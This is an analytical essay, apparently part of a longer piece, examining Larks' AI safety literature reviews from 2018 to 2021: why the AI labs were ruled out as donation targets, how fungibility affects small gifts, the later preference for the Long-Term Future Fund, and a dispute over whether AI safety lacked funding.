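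Later surveys moved further in this direction. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* is organised by research agenda (a line of work with a shared goal) and names the people pursuing each one. This allows lab and university researchers to be listed together, without assigning joint papers to a single employer. The disadvantage is that donors can't give money to an agenda, only to the people or organisations working on it.

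Recent counts by organisation still depend heavily on how they credit joint work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers papers accepted at three major machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of almost 56,000 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. When each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, DeepMind has 42, slightly fewer than MATS (48), a training programme for new safety researchers, and Mila (46), a research institute in Montreal. When a paper counts for every organisation involved, the labs dominate, with 107 for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

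Part of this difference comes from stricter rules for companies than for institutes such as Mila. A company received credit for leading a paper only if its own authors had led it. But the result fits the pattern in Larks' 2020 edition, where DeepMind's researchers contributed to more papers than they led.

The conference figures also leave out most blog posts and unpublished reports, so they miss a large part of the field. Few of the papers they do include now come from the organisations that Larks' readers were choosing between. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* tracks, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

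## Why the labs were ruled out for donations

Larks ended each lab's entry with a sentence or two about donations. OpenAI had strong funding, and its safety team was part of a larger organisation, so Larks thought individual donors would find it hard to "appreciably support their work". DeepMind belonged to Google, and Anthropic was a well-funded for-profit startup that Larks did not expect to "need or want" donations. Larks suggested all three as places to work, calling OpenAI and DeepMind potentially "excellent" and Anthropic potentially "good".

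Larks gave the same advice on OpenAI and DeepMind, word for word, in the 2018, 2020 and 2021 editions. In 2018 Larks described OpenAI as a charity, but by 2020 it had a for-profit arm and Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in it. Larks had already ruled OpenAI out in 2018, so its move into business can't explain that decision.

In 2018 Larks used the DeepMind wording for Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, and similar wording for the Australian National University, whose researchers had written several relevant papers. In that year's coded conclusion, Larks wrote that the university, OpenAI and DeepMind had all done good work, but did not think small donors could meaningfully support it.

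### What a small gift would change

Larks never set out the argument in full, but it is easy to reconstruct. Donors should judge a gift by what it adds. A well-funded lab would probably do the same safety research without a small donation, and any extra work the donation paid for might have nothing to do with safety. Good research at a lab is therefore not a reason for a small donor to give to it.

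Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was 100,000 times as large as a $10,000 donation. A donor could ask OpenAI to spend the $10,000 on safety, but OpenAI could then cut its own spending on the safety team by the same amount and use the savings elsewhere, leaving the team no better off.

Larks raised this problem in 2021 when discussing the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which lets donors reserve their gifts for a particular university group. If an organisation offsets a fraction *f* of a reserved gift *g*, then

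extra money for the donor's chosen purpose = (1 − *f*) × *g*

Larks guessed that the offset for small donors to BERI might be about 100%, which would leave BERI with no extra money. That matters less at BERI, because nearly everything it supports is meant to protect the long-term future. A lab could spend the freed money on more powerful AI.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a rich lab has a well-funded safety team. A wealthy company can keep one of its teams short of staff or computers, and Larks had no budget figures for any lab's safety work. DeepMind's safety researchers may have wanted more than Google gave them, but an outside donor had no good way to find this out and no obvious way to get money to them.

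The argument also applies only to small gifts. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy then joined OpenAI's board. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's total AI spending in 2020, which Larks estimated at about $19 million. A donor giving this much can negotiate terms beforehand, and a board member has a say in decisions well beyond the use of the grant, so such a gift could be worthwhile even if it paid for no extra research.

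Larks mentioned the grant in 2021 only to explain a change on the board, and did not say whether the grant had been a good idea. It expired that year and Karnofsky left the board, so any influence that came with his seat was temporary.

Small donors could still help lab research indirectly, by supporting people who work with the labs or later join them. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) passes on donations, many of them to individuals and small projects. Its largest grant in 2020 was $150,000 for the doctorate of Richard Ngo, who had co-written two of the DeepMind papers in that year's review. The drawback is that donors may pay for someone's training and a lab may then decide what that person works on.

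### Nonprofits that did not need the money either

In 2021 Larks treated several nonprofits much like the labs:

| 2021 entry | Type | Why it did not seem to need small gifts | Comment on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | lab | strong funding; safety team inside a larger organisation | could be excellent |
| DeepMind | lab | part of Google | could be excellent |
| Anthropic | lab | well-funded for-profit startup | could be good |
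| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | nonprofit | not looking for donations | hiring |
| Redwood Research | nonprofit | ample funding | none |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | think tank | $50m from Open Philanthropy that year | none |
| Open Philanthropy | grantmaker | very wealthy backers | could be good |

Redwood, which tests safety ideas on working AI systems, is the clearest case because it had recently suggested that more funding would not allow it to produce much more. Larks only assumed that $50 million was enough for CSET, a Washington group that advises the US government on new technologies.

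Larks was less strict with some other rich nonprofits. MIRI had around $30 million, enough for about five years, and was not running a fundraiser, but Larks linked to its donation page for anyone who still wanted to give. The entries for the three labs have no such link, and neither do those for ARC, Redwood and CSET.

Larks did not give capabilities research as a reason for refusing to fund the labs in 2020 or 2021. Such research did not rule out the nonprofit Ought either. The only paper in Ought's 2021 entry had the #Capabilities tag, and Larks still told readers where to donate to Ought.

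A donor who rules out a lab only because it is rich should reconsider if it runs short of money, but one who thinks the lab is bringing dangerous AI closer should still refuse, since the gift could do harm. Larks had raised this stronger objection to capabilities research in general but did not use it to rule out the labs. The omission is most surprising in the 2021 entry for OpenAI, where Larks called GPT-3 one of the biggest capabilities achievements by anyone.

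### The best work and the least need

In the coded conclusion of the 2020 review, Larks wrote that more and more of the best work was happening in places unlikely to benefit from extra money, and named FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Larks was very pleased that DeepMind and OpenAI had such productive teams, but thought there was little for donors to do there.

Larks repeated the point in plain text in 2021, this time with Anthropic in FHI's place on the list, and wrote that the best work was increasingly "inside companies". Larks again called the shift toward companies a good development overall, but now praised only DeepMind's team for its productivity, which fits the departure of most of OpenAI's safety team.

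Larks still had not reviewed any research led by Anthropic, so readers could not check Anthropic's place on the list. Larks may have been relying on the founders' earlier work at OpenAI, or on private knowledge, but did not say.

### Where Larks gave instead

In 2018 Larks chose CHAI and GCRI for donations. CHAI's research had impressed Larks, and GCRI had produced a lot on a very small budget. Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but stopped because MIRI now disclosed too little and had large reserves. Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already finished, with no application process.

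In 2020 Larks intended to make a "significant" donation to CHAI, which seemed the most likely of the first-class technical groups to benefit from more money. Larks also gave to the LTFF again and expected to give to BERI.

CHAI then had enough money for about 21 months. In the 2021 edition, Larks reported that Open Philanthropy had granted CHAI $12 million and that it now had enough money for more than six years. This complicates the contrast between labs and nonprofits, because if Open Philanthropy would have covered CHAI's needs anyway, a small donor's gift in 2020 may have changed little there too. Larks could hardly have known how large the coming grant would be, but large funders had already supported CHAI.

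In 2021 Larks gave only to the LTFF, and BERI was probably the second choice. In the coded passage, Larks explained that many of the groups doing the best research were for-profit companies or were well funded for their current plans, and that others did not disclose enough for Larks to evaluate them.

Larks thought the LTFF's support for individual safety researchers was extremely valuable, and wanted the fund to have enough money for skilled people to rely on it for a career. Donations beyond the fund's immediate needs could still affect whether a researcher leaves a secure job, because the researcher needs to know that there will be grants next year as well as this year.

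Other evidence also favoured the LTFF. Larks estimated that it had granted about $5 million in 2021, up from $1.5 million in 2020, and that 85% of the 2021 money had gone to grants Larks would have made. When Larks asked organisations which group other than themselves they would most like to see funded, the LTFF was by far the most common answer. Some of those organisations may have hoped for grants from it, but Larks thought most of the answers were honest.

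The choice was harder to reconcile with Larks' insistence on public information. The LTFF's website omitted its two latest grant rounds, and its figure for total payouts was about $3.5 million out of date. Larks criticised this at length but still donated, because the fund had privately shared adequate information. That may have been sound for Larks, but readers who hadn't seen the private information had less reason to do the same.

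Giving through a fund was also a change from 2018, when Larks declined to give through another grantmaker, preferring to evaluate recipients directly. By 2021 the labs and several of the strongest nonprofits did not need small gifts, and one person could not easily find and assess the individual researchers who did. Leaving that work to a fund therefore made more sense than in 2018.

### The dispute over whether AI safety needed money

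One commenter on the 2020 review counted only four of 17 organisations that were publicly asking for donations: GCRI, AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk and BERI. The commenter inferred that AI safety as a whole did not seem very short of funding, and recommended BERI as the best remaining option.

The head of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, replied that the LTFF was looking for money too, and the commenter accepted the correction. A commenter who worked at CSER agreed that BERI was a good choice, but pointed out that CSER, FHI and CHAI were always open to donations. FHI had also told Larks after publication that it could not share the requested financial information but would still appreciate gifts.

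A commenter writing for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that does outreach on existential risks, disagreed most strongly. The commenter thought it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to believe that AI safety had all the funding it could use. FLI was short of money for policy research that required technical knowledge. Congress had just told the US standards agency, NIST, to develop a framework for assessing AI risk, and FLI wanted to connect technical researchers with that effort.

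These commenters had an obvious interest in encouraging donations to their own organisations, but the review partly supports them. The count of four left out MIRI, which was not running a formal fundraiser in 2020 but told Larks that it would welcome donations. It also left out AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme for people entering the field, which had about $29,000 and planned to spend $53,000. Whether the camp hired professional staff depended on how much it raised.

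The reader's inference also confuses not asking for donations with having no use for them. An organisation might not ask the public for money because fundraising takes time, or because a few large donors already pay for its current plans, and still be able to do more with a bigger budget. Redwood had said it could not do much more with extra money, but most organisations in the 2020 review had said nothing so definite.

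Nonprofits' finances could also change quickly. In 2021 FLI received $25 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, though it used the money for a new grant programme. Larks also expected large grants from the FTX Foundation, which was about to begin distributing profits from a cryptocurrency exchange, but the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Larks' view that many nonprofits had enough money was reasonable in December 2021, but it was a poor guide to their needs a year later.

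### Working at a lab

Larks' advice to apply for jobs at the labs fits the view that safety depends on persuading AI researchers. Larks hoped that a growing share of them would voluntarily choose safer methods. In 2020 Larks reviewed a paper in which Haydn Belfield of CSER argued that AI workers had significant power to change their employers' behaviour and would probably keep it. Larks agreed, but noted that Belfield did not discuss how to get those workers to care about the right things. One way would be to hire more people who already cared.

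However, Larks did not apply the donation test to jobs. If a good candidate turns down a safety job at DeepMind, the lab may hire someone almost as good, so the first candidate would have added only the difference between them. Larks considered talented technical researchers one of the field's main shortages, which suggests the difference could be large. But in the lab entries, Larks recommended the jobs in a single sentence and did not discuss this difference.

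A safety researcher inside a lab can study models that outsiders may not be able to use, and can influence the colleagues who build them. But they may also help the lab attract staff and reassure the public, even if the lab ignores their research when it is inconvenient.

Larks' silence about capabilities is more serious in the career advice than in the advice on donations. A $10,000 gift would hardly speed up a company with a billion-dollar investment, but a talented employee might. Someone deciding whether to follow the career advice would need to know which team the job was on, how much the work would help the lab build stronger models, and whether the lab would let its safety researchers slow it down.
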